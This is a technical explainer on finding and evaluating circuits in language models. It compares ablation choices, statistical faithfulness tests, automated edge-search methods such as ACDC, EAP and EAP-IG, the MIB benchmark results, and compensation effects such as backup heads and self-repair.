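Averaging the size of each prompt's error prevents errors from cancelling out, but it doesn't reveal missing components. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. If there are nine, a circuit containing any five of them gives the right result on every prompt, even if the other four receive counterfactual inputs and vote the other way. All 126 possible five-component circuits therefore have zero error.

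Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue that something similar can happen in real models when several related signals feed into a function that levels off. Once enough of the signals agree, the rest make little difference. By default, their method would rank the five-component circuit above the full set of nine because it is smaller. They therefore advise reading such scores as evidence that the chosen paths are sufficient, not that they include everything the model uses.

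### How the ablation changes the score

A circuit has no faithfulness score until a tester decides how to ablate the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- which values to insert;
- whether to treat token positions separately;
- whether to disrupt a clean run or restore a counterfactual one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

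They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices throughout.

To see how much this matters, they tested the IOI circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as heads connected by particular edges, but they tested it by ablating whole heads outside it, so heads inside the circuit could still exchange signals along edges that the circuit does not include. Ablating the edges outside the circuit blocks those signals. This raised the score substantially, although one might expect it to lower the score. In the version that best represented Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which ablated edges and kept the circuit's token positions separate, the median was well over 100%, compared with the 87% they had reported.

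Inserting values from individual three-name sentences gave lower scores than inserting averages over such sentences, but the difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues ablated heads, not edges. Ablating at every token position, instead of distinguishing the positions that the circuit specifies, also consistently lowered the score. Some combinations of choices produced scores below 0%, which means that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one. Miller and colleagues argue that with such results, the original researchers would have had much less confidence in the circuit and might have included different edges.

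Even details of the prompts affected the circuit's score. The score was higher when the right name came second in the sentence than when it came first. It also rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences used to calculate the averages. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

The inserted values can change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that earlier researchers had found in Pythia 2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced activations throughout the model with averages (mean ablation), it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete who played a different sport (resample ablation), both the fully ablated model and the circuit were right 0% of the time. The circuit did much better with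 mean ablation, which requires it only to supply the right answer. Resample ablation also requires it to overcome signals favouring a wrong one. The result does not refute the earlier researchers' claim, because they were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact rather than to find a full circuit.

These disagreements persist even when the researcher knows exactly which program the model implements, because the correct circuit still depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues tested this with Tracr, which compiles short programs into the weights of small transformers. One of these programs calculates, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". An edge from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same on every prompt. Resample ablation preserves that information, so the circuit can leave out the edge, but zero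 ablation destroys it, so the circuit has to include the edge.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should only explain which name the model chooses. Some testing choices follow from how the circuit is defined. A circuit defined by edges needs edge ablation, and one defined at particular token positions needs a test that keeps those positions separate.

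As in the "Nobel Peace" example, the direction of the test matters because the circuit's clean values, when restored in a counterfactual run, can contain information that arrived through edges outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run prevents this.

### Statistical tests

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing how well other circuits would do. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) develops statistical tests for evaluating circuits. Three of them are strict tests of whether a circuit behaves as an ideal one would.

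In the equivalence test, an ideal circuit should do better than the full model on about half the prompts and worse on the other half, as if by chance. Shi and colleagues allowed a margin of ten percentage points either way. Because the test counts only which does better on each prompt, a circuit with large errors in both directions could still pass.

**Independence.** If the circuit alone performs the task, the rest of the model should be unable to perform it once the circuit is removed. Its performance on a prompt should then be statistically independent of the full model's performance on the same prompt.

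**Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. An edge in the circuit counts as unnecessary if there is significant evidence that its effect does not exceed 90% of these random effects.

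Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. The Docstring circuit completes the list of argument names in a Python function's documentation. The percentages show how often each circuit did better than the full model.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
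| Induction | Two layers, attention only | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Four layers, attention only | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

The paper gives conflicting results on whether the Docstring circuit is minimal. The main text reports that the circuit passes the minimality test, but the appendix says that fewer than half of the edges differ significantly from random ones.

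None of the circuits from trained models is equivalent to the full model. The passes also call for some caution, because a circuit passes the first two tests when the data show no fault, which is more likely with a small sample. The induction circuit's data consisted of 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a faulty circuit passes their tests.

Shi and colleagues found substantial failures of minimality. They could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had shown only that each head in the IOI circuit has some effect, which doesn't rule out unnecessary edges between heads. The IOI circuit's faithfulness also rose and fell as Shi and colleagues removed more edges, which they connect to mechanisms such as the negative name movers.

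A more flexible test compares a circuit with random ones. Shi and colleagues generated 100 random circuits at each of several sizes by adding random paths from the input to the output. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than those containing 30%. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, even though they fall short of the ideal.

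Shi and colleagues also tested whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. But when ablation used counterfactual values, ablating the whole model did less harm on the IOI and greater-than tasks than ablating the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

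### Causal scrubbing

These tests check which parts of the model matter. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests claims about what each part computes. As Miller and colleagues explain, the experimenter replaces a component's value with its value on another prompt, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the claim is right. For example, if a component supposedly detects whether a number is even, its value on 4 should work as well as its value on 8. Path patching involves no such claim about the important paths, which receive the original prompt.

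The earlier experiments on the S-Inhibition heads show how this test can reject an explanation. If these heads passed on only the position of the repeated name's first mention, replacing their output with their output from a sentence with different names in the same positions would leave the logit difference unchanged. The replacement lowered it from 3.55 to 2.45, so the explanation is incomplete. A path-patching test that only included the heads among the important components would not have revealed the error.

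Causal scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the expanded graph described earlier. It usually needs more distinct prompts than path patching, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give this as one reason path patching takes less compute. Miller and colleagues add that the full method is often impractical because there are so many paths.

### What to report

A circuit's score depends on the prompts, the ablation, the metric, whether the test ablated heads or edges, and whether it kept token positions separate, so a tester should state all of these along with the result. For the IOI circuit, "87% faithful" means that the circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on prompts from 15 templates, with the names in both orders. The test replaced the output of every head outside the circuit, and of the circuit's heads at token positions outside the circuit, with averages over three-name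 sentences from the same template.

Testers should also report how results vary across prompts, for example with the median and interquartile range, and whether they averaged before or after calculating percentages. Miller and colleagues recommend examining the worst case as well as the average. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest error on any prompt when rare failures matter, since a mechanism that explains the model's behavior on most prompts may not be the one it uses on the rest.

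## Automating the choice of edges

Wang and colleagues used attention patterns to decide which connections to patch next. A program without that judgement has to test many more connections. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges: the 28,512 head-to-head edges counted earlier and 3,979 that involve the MLP blocks, the input or the output. Patching each edge once on each of 100 pairs of prompts takes about 3.2 million runs. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more compute.

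### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept most of this cost and automate the researcher's decisions instead. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), works backwards from the output, as a search by hand does:

1. Take the whole graph as the current circuit and choose a threshold τ.
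2. Visit the components in order, from the output to the input.
3. At each component, replace the signal on one incoming edge with its counterfactual value. Edges that the algorithm has already removed keep their counterfactual values too.
4. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. If the increase is below τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
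5. Repeat for every other incoming edge, then move to the next component.

ACDC tests each edge in the partly reduced circuit rather than in the intact model. When two edges are redundant, patching either one alone has no effect, so a program that scores edges separately would discard both. ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then keeps the other, because patching that one now changes the output. The resulting circuit works but is incomplete, and the order of testing determines which edge it contains. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results on an induction task.

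The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. In the small graph used earlier (A = x, B = 2A, C = B, output = A + B + C), the output is 15 on the clean prompt and 5 on the counterfactual. If ACDC measures the distance from 15 instead of the KL divergence, removing the edge into the output from C or from B adds 4 to the distance, and removing the one from A adds 2. With τ = 3, ACDC removes only the edge from A and returns a circuit of four edges. With τ = 5, it removes all three because each adds less than 5, so the output falls to its counterfactual value and the circuit is empty.

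### Recovering published circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand. On the greater-than task, it selected 68 edges, all of them in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of that circuit's component types. On 50 IOI prompts from one template, it found nine heads that were enough to perform the task, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The IOI run took eight minutes on one GPU, partly because it didn't separate each head's queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

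The nine heads did not include the negative name movers. Lowering the threshold from 0.0575 to 0.00398 added them, but the circuit then had 443 edges and included heads that Wang and colleagues had not found, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When ACDC used logit difference instead of KL divergence, it missed the negative name movers at every threshold. Removing these heads raises the logit difference, so a search that favors a high logit difference discards them.

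To compare settings without choosing a single threshold, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds. At each one, they recorded the share of hand-found edges that ACDC recovered and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. They summarised the trade-off as the area under a curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect recovery and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

| Task | KL divergence, counterfactual values | Task's own measure, counterfactual values | KL divergence, zero ablation |
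|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

Zero ablation lowered the scores on all three tasks but recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly, while counterfactual values scored only 0.679 and 0.200 on the same two circuits. No combination of measure and ablation was best in every case, although Conmy and colleagues consider KL divergence the least flawed measure they tried.

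The AUC also treats the hand-found circuits as correct, which they may not be. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues had to turn a diagram of head groups into individual edges, so they connected every head in one group to every head in the next. Together with the MLP connections, this gave 1,041 edges. Shi and colleagues' minimality tests suggest that many edges in the IOI and greater-than circuits are unnecessary. A search that correctly leaves out these edges would get a lower AUC.

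### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, replaces the patched runs with an estimate from calculus. Let L be a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference, and let hᵥ be the clean input to a receiver v. Since that input is a sum, patching the edge from u to v adds the change in u's output:

δ = z′ᵤ − zᵤ

where zᵤ is u's output on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ its output on the counterfactual. An exact patch needs a new run to find L(hᵥ + δ). For a small change, however,

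L(hᵥ + δ) ≈ L(hᵥ) + δ · ∇ᵥL

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in v's input changes. The estimated effect of the patch is therefore

EAP score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

A single backward pass, the calculation that developers also use to train models, gives the gradient at every receiver. One clean run and one counterfactual run give the change in every sender. A program can then score each of the 32,491 edges by multiplying its sender's change by its receiver's gradient, without running the model again. For 100 pairs of prompts, 200 ordinary runs and 100 backward passes replace 3.2 million patched runs.

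In the small graph, the estimate is exact. The edge from A to B carries a change of −2, and the output changes by 4 for each unit of change in B's input, so the score is −8. If the output is A + B × C instead, the gradient at B's input is 24 on the clean prompt and the score is −48, but the real effect is −32. They differ because the gradient falls as B and C shrink, and EAP uses only its value on the clean prompt.

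### When the gradient is flat

The error can be much larger where a function levels off. Suppose a component computes tanh(s), which rises steeply near s = 0 and approaches 1 for large s. An edge supplies s = 3 on the clean prompt and s = 0 on the counterfactual. Patching the edge lowers the component's output from 0.995 to 0. But the gradient at s = 3 is only about 0.01, so EAP estimates a change of −0.03 and ranks this essential edge among the unimportant ones.

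Hanna and colleagues, who raised this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address it with integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the vectors that represent the two prompts' tokens and averages the gradient over several blends:

EAP-IG score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

where k runs from 1 to m, and x and x′ are the clean and counterfactual token vectors. With m = 5, the tanh example has gradients at s = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Their average is about 0.23, so the estimated change is −0.70. This is still too small, but large enough for the search to notice the edge. In the example with B × C, five steps give −35.2, much closer to −32 than EAP's −48.

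Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence. On the clean prompt, the full model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and EAP would score every edge at zero. The blended prompts produce different predictions, so their gradients are informative. In theory, EAP-IG with m steps takes m times as long as EAP, and Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough.

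"Have Faith in Faithfulness" compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact edge patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet … are", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. The task requires the edge from the input to the first MLP block, and EAP scored that edge too low. EAP also selected many heads with no incoming edges, which carry only counterfactual information. Deleting these heads left nothing of the EAP circuits with 100 or 200 edges. EAP-IG avoided this failure, and it also improved faithfulness by about 0.1 on small greater-than circuits and by at least 0.2 on naming the country of a given capital.

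EAP-IG did not always match exact patching. On IOI, circuits from exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6 when measured by logit difference. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects than EAP's did, but it ranked all the edges no better overall. Its selection agreed more closely with exact patching than EAP's did only among roughly the top 50 edges. That may be enough, because most of the remaining edges have little effect.

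These results also weaken the case for judging a search by how well it recovers a published circuit. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* had found that EAP's circuits shared most of their components with circuits found by hand, yet some EAP circuits could not perform the task. A search that misses one essential edge can produce a circuit that fails at the task, even though the overlap barely changes.

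### Turning scores into a circuit

After scoring the edges, researchers still have to choose which ones to keep. The simplest rule keeps the n edges with the largest absolute scores, so it can include edges that hurt the model's performance. It can also select an edge that isn't connected to the input or the output through other selected edges. Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy search produced more faithful circuits than this rule. They aimed for circuits small enough for a person to study, with 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance.

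Nikankin and colleagues, who entered a 2025 competition described below, noticed that EAP-IG gives some edges a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another. They repeatedly resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the highest-scoring helpful edges and filled the rest by absolute score, which lets a researcher control the balance between helpful and harmful edges. They replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices under given constraints.

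### Learning which edges to keep

Scoring edges separately ignores how they work together. Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead adjusts all the edges at once. It turns the switch iₑ from the faithfulness test into a number mₑ between 0 and 1:

input to v = Σ [mₑzᵤ + (1 − mₑ)z′ᵤ]

A value of 0.8 therefore passes along 80% of the current signal and 20% of the counterfactual one. The program learns these numbers, called a mask, by gradient descent while leaving the model's weights unchanged. A typical objective for this kind of method is

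KL(full model, masked model) + λ × (sum of all mₑ)

The KL term penalises changes in the model's predictions, and the other term penalises keeping edges. A larger λ produces a smaller circuit. At the end, the program rounds each mₑ to 0 or 1.

This approach can detect that two edges matter only together, because removing either one changes the gradient for the other. But the extra freedom may also lead it to find circuits that don't exist. Conmy and colleagues ran their searches on networks with shuffled weights, which had no learned circuit to find. An older method that learns a mask over components rather than edges still reduced the KL divergence there, especially with zero ablation. The researchers take this as evidence that such methods are somewhat more prone to this error than ACDC.

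Mask learning also requires a separate training run for each task and can use a lot of memory. Researchers can reduce the training time by starting from EAP-IG's scores instead of an uninformed mask.

### Pruning heads before patching

Andersen and colleagues' Accelerated Path Patching (APP) reduces the number of heads that path patching has to test. It uses FLAP, a pruning method for making models smaller. FLAP scores heads by the size of their weights and activations and removes those with the lowest scores. FLAP needs only a few runs, but it can discard a head that is active only on the task under study.

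Andersen and colleagues therefore developed a contrastive version, which multiplies the size of each weight by the difference between its inputs on the clean and counterfactual prompts:

|W| × ‖X clean − X counterfactual‖

A head scores near zero if it receives the same input from both prompts, but it can score highly if its input depends on which name is repeated, even if it is inactive on most text. The score does not measure whether the difference affects the answer, so path patching is still needed to test the remaining heads.

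In GPT-2 small, contrastive pruning could remove 68% of the heads on average and still match the performance of the path-patching circuits, while ordinary FLAP could remove 45%. Both methods kept about 86% of the heads that path patching had selected. But the pruned models were still larger than the path-patching circuits, so pruning could not replace patching. APP keeps every head that either pruning method selects, which reduces the search space by 56% on average. It then runs path patching on the remaining heads, which took 60–93% less computation than patching the full model.

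The savings can exceed 56% because path patching tests pairs of heads. If 44% of the heads remain, evenly spread across the layers, only about 19% of the pairs remain. But path patching cannot recover a head that both pruning methods have removed. APP also automates the choice of heads at each stage with a statistical cut-off, but users must still choose how many standard deviations from the average count as a large effect.

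### A shared benchmark

Until recently, most papers tested their method on their own prompts with their own measure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark on which Brunello and colleagues later tested IPE. Its circuit track uses IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and the newer Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A fifth model was specially trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so researchers can check directly whether a method finds the right edges.

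The benchmark fixes the counterfactual for each prompt and keeps one set of test prompts private. For IOI, the private prompts use names and objects that do not appear in the public ones. Each entry supplies circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 50%, or scores from which the organisers can build them. The benchmark then measures faithfulness f at each size k and calculates two summary scores:

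CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. CMD, the circuit–model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, so lower is better. If a method's circuits all had a faithfulness of 0.8, its CPR would be 0.8 and its CMD 0.2. If they all had 1.2, the CPR would rise to 1.2 while the CMD stayed at 0.2. CPR therefore suits someone looking for the components that help, and CMD suits someone trying to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

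Both scores are largely insensitive to how a method performs on very small circuits, because they weight each range of sizes by its width. Sizes up to 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the total range. A method that recovered nothing with 1% of the edges and everything with 2% or more would have a CMD of about 0.01, which is nearly perfect. Yet Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits of that size. Anyone choosing a method to find a readable circuit therefore also needs to know its faithfulness at the relevant size.

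Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best on average on both scores, followed closely by ordinary EAP and one mask-learning method. Methods that selected whole components did poorly, partly because the benchmark counts every outgoing edge of a selected component towards the circuit's size. Searching with counterfactual values worked better than searching with averages, which is unsurprising because the benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactual values.

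In the earlier comparison with IPE, exact edge patching did well on IOI in GPT-2 small but much worse than gradient estimates in Qwen-2.5. The estimates can do better than the exact effects they approximate because the edges with the largest individual effects do not necessarily form the best set. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer prompts for exact patching because it was so slow, which makes the comparison less clear.

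### Results since the benchmark appeared

Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits in the 2025 competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the private prompts, and the table shows those for Qwen-2.5. EAP-IG appears twice because one version blends the inputs and the other blends the signals inside the model. The second version takes longer in deeper models.

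| Method | IOI, CMD | IOI, CPR | Multiple choice, CMD | Multiple choice, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, blended internal signals | 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Stable edges and integer programming | 0.01 | 1.71 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Combined scores from four methods | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0.04 | 1.19 |

The two scores in the same row must come from different circuits, because an average faithfulness of 1.63 would make the CMD at least 0.63. The same edge scores can produce different circuits. Choosing the edges with the largest positive effects favours CPR, while choosing those with the largest effects of either sign includes the harmful edges needed for a good CMD score.

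The last row is the entry by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, who averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. They report that this gave the best overall results on the leaderboard for both measures. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, though they credit the combination with the strongest CPR scores and Nikankin and colleagues' edge selection with especially strong CMD scores. The combined method had results only for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5. Nikankin and colleagues' method covered more models, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. The competition did not compare running times.

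*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) reported results for RelP, which calculates gradients through a modified version of the model. On Llama-3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three of the benchmark's five tasks and the second best on the other two. The comparison used the baselines from the original benchmark paper, so it does not show whether RelP beats the competition entries.

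Gradient methods have made it practical to search models with billions of parameters. On IOI, several of them have a CMD of 0.04 or less in all four models, so the task no longer distinguishes them well. The ARC questions are harder. On the more difficult set, Llama-3.1's CMD was 0.22 with EAP-IG and 0.18 with EAP, so EAP-IG's improved estimate did not help there.

### Searching without a counterfactual

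Most of these methods need matched prompts. In CircuitKIT, the library by Seth and colleagues, 11 of the 13 methods require a counterfactual for every clean prompt. Methods that need only the clean prompt don't require writing pairs, but researchers use them to answer a less specific question.

The information flow routes method, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, compares the vector a sender writes with the vector a receiver reads. It keeps the edge if the two are very similar, since this suggests that the sender supplied much of the input. It does not test whether the receiver's input affects the answer. On an IOI sentence, a head that carries grammatical information may contribute as much to the stream as one that identifies John as the repeated name. Without a second prompt, the method cannot separate the two. The single-run method in the comparison of English and Chinese had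 the same weakness.

The benchmark results are consistent with this. For IOI, information flow routes had a CMD of 0.28 on GPT-2 small, far better than 0.75 for random edges but much worse than 0.03 for EAP. On Llama-3.1, they scored 0.84, worse than random. The benchmark favours methods that use counterfactuals because it tests circuits on the same contrast those methods use. These scores therefore do not mean that the routes fail to describe how information moves in general.

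Contextual decomposition divides every internal signal into a relevant part, which comes from the component under study, and an irrelevant part, which comes from everything else. It then carries both parts forward through the model and measures how much of the relevant part reaches the prediction. Addition keeps the parts separate, but multiplication mixes them:

(r₁ + i₁)(r₂ + i₂) = r₁r₂ + r₁i₂ + i₁r₂ + i₁i₂

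The two middle terms depend on both parts, so the method needs a rule for assigning them. Different rules give the component different amounts of credit, and CircuitKIT's version approximates this step in some MLP blocks. A counterfactual patch doesn't need such a rule because the model itself computes the result.

IBCircuit, the other clean-only option in CircuitKIT, learns a mask. The mask is trained, for 1,000 rounds by default, to preserve the model's performance while limiting how much information passes through the components. Unlike information flow routes, IBCircuit intervenes on the model. But it selects for whatever the model needs to perform well on the clean prompts, which may include components that recognise English or predict that a name comes next.

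### Decisions that remain

The benchmark's organisers have already made most of the decisions in a circuit study by choosing the tasks, the counterfactuals and the measure. A researcher studying a new behaviour has to make these choices, and no search can correct a poor one. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the IOI counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over that random name, rather than producing the right name. A program will find a circuit for either task, whether or not it is the one the researcher meant to study.

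The researcher also has to decide what counts as a separate part of the model. To save time, Conmy and colleagues merged all token positions when they ran ACDC on the Docstring task. Their circuit therefore could not show that head 1.4 has two functions at different positions, which researchers had found by hand.

Researchers must then choose a threshold or a circuit size. The benchmark avoids this choice by averaging over many sizes, but anyone studying a circuit has to pick one size. On IOI, one of ACDC's two thresholds produced a circuit of nine known heads, and the other produced a much larger circuit that included both the negative name movers and heads with no known role. Faithfulness alone is not enough to choose between them, because adding edges often raises the score.

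All these methods output a set of edges or components but don't explain what any of them does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes the search for circuits as increasingly automated but the explanation of their parts as still largely a human task. For example, researchers used ACDC in 2023 to study how GPT-2 small predicts "he" or "she". ACDC picked out unexpected token positions that helped the model choose the right pronoun, but people had to work out why those positions mattered.

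## When later components react to a patch

When an experimenter patches one component, every later component that reads from it gets a different input and may change its output. A later head can make up for part of what the patch removed. The patched component then scores too low, and a head that does nothing until another fails may get no score.

### Two meanings of "second-order"

A "second-order" effect can mean influence that passes through a downstream component. For example, patching component A changes the output of a later component B, which in turn changes the prediction. The term can also mean an interaction, which is the effect of patching several components together minus the sum of their separate effects. Scores for single components do not include interactions.

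Suppose the output is the sum of what a primary head and a backup head write. On the clean prompt, the primary writes 4 and the backup writes max(0, 3 − primary). On the counterfactual, both write 0.

| Patch in the clean run | Primary | Backup | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Primary, backup recomputes | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Primary, backup frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
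| Backup alone | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With the backup head frozen, patching the primary head lowers the output by 4, which is the primary's direct effect. When the backup recomputes, it restores 3, which is the primary's influence through a downstream component. The interaction is also 3, because patching both heads lowers the output by 4, while the drops from patching each head alone add up to 1.

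The two figures agree here because the backup reads from the primary and the output adds their contributions. Heads that don't read from each other can also interact, as in the earlier case of a component that needs only one of two signals.

A gradient estimate also misses the backup. On the clean prompt, the backup stays at 0 when the primary moves slightly away from 4, so the estimate attributes the full drop of 4 to the primary and nothing to the backup.

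Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes this as a general weakness of methods that change one thing and watch the result, because they miss causes when several are each sufficient. He adds that causal dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. For example, if the backup wrote max(0, 4 − primary), it would make up the whole loss. The primary would affect the backup, and a change in the backup would affect the output, yet patching the primary would leave the output unchanged. A researcher who traces a circuit one connection at a time therefore can't assume that the first component in a chain of real connections affects the output.

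### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

The best-known case is the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating the three name movers and measuring the other heads' direct effects again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much these backups restore. On the paper's prompts, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

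Wang and colleagues found that only four of the eight backups resemble name movers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues later used 1,000 IOI prompts and three-name counterfactuals to measure how much each head helps the model before and after ablating the name movers. A negative number means the head lowers the logit difference.

| Head | Group | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
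| 10.2 | Backup | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |

Head 10.2 behaves like the backup in the small example. But three of the four backups that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had almost the same effect in both conditions, with a change of at most 0.02, so by this measure they don't take over from the name movers. However, Wang and colleagues selected heads by their direct effects, while the effects here are total effects, which also include the responses of later heads.

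Compensation also makes the most important name mover, head 9.9, look minor when it is removed. Restoring it in a counterfactual run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it from a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. Denoising therefore ranked it first among the 144 heads, while noising ranked it twelfth. Similarly, in the small example, restoring the primary in a counterfactual run raises the output by 4, because the backup writes 0 there, but removing it from a clean run lowers the output by 1.

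Denoising is not a general solution, though. Noising ranked all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, but denoising ranked only one of them, head 5.5, that high. Restoring one of these heads does little while the heads it works with still have their counterfactual values.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favor models with backups. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

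They used 1,209 prompts that ask the model to recall a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction with the total effect of replacing the layer's output with values from other prompts. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

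To find out why, the researchers ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after they ablated an earlier one. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrew severed heads. Several late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the top prediction, which the researchers call erasure. After the ablation, these blocks lowered it less.

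Later components responded most strongly when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. The measured effect of ablating such a layer is therefore less than a third of its direct effect. Attention layers contributed much more to the compensation when the ablated layer was early, while almost all of it came from MLP blocks when layer 23 of 32 was ablated.

McGrath and colleagues, who originally wanted to automate ablation studies, warn that ranking components by total effect does not fully reflect how the intact model works. But they removed all the heads in a layer, which is a large change, and tested only factual recall.

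### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from The Pile, the dataset on which its developers trained it, and they repeated the experiment on other models. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

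where the logit is that of the actual next token. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model recovered almost none of the head's lost effect, and sometimes it predicted the next token better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single, simple explanation, but they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

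**Layer normalisation.** The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the size of the numbers in it. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream tends to reduce the scale to a smaller value, S′, which makes every remaining contribution larger. If nothing else responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

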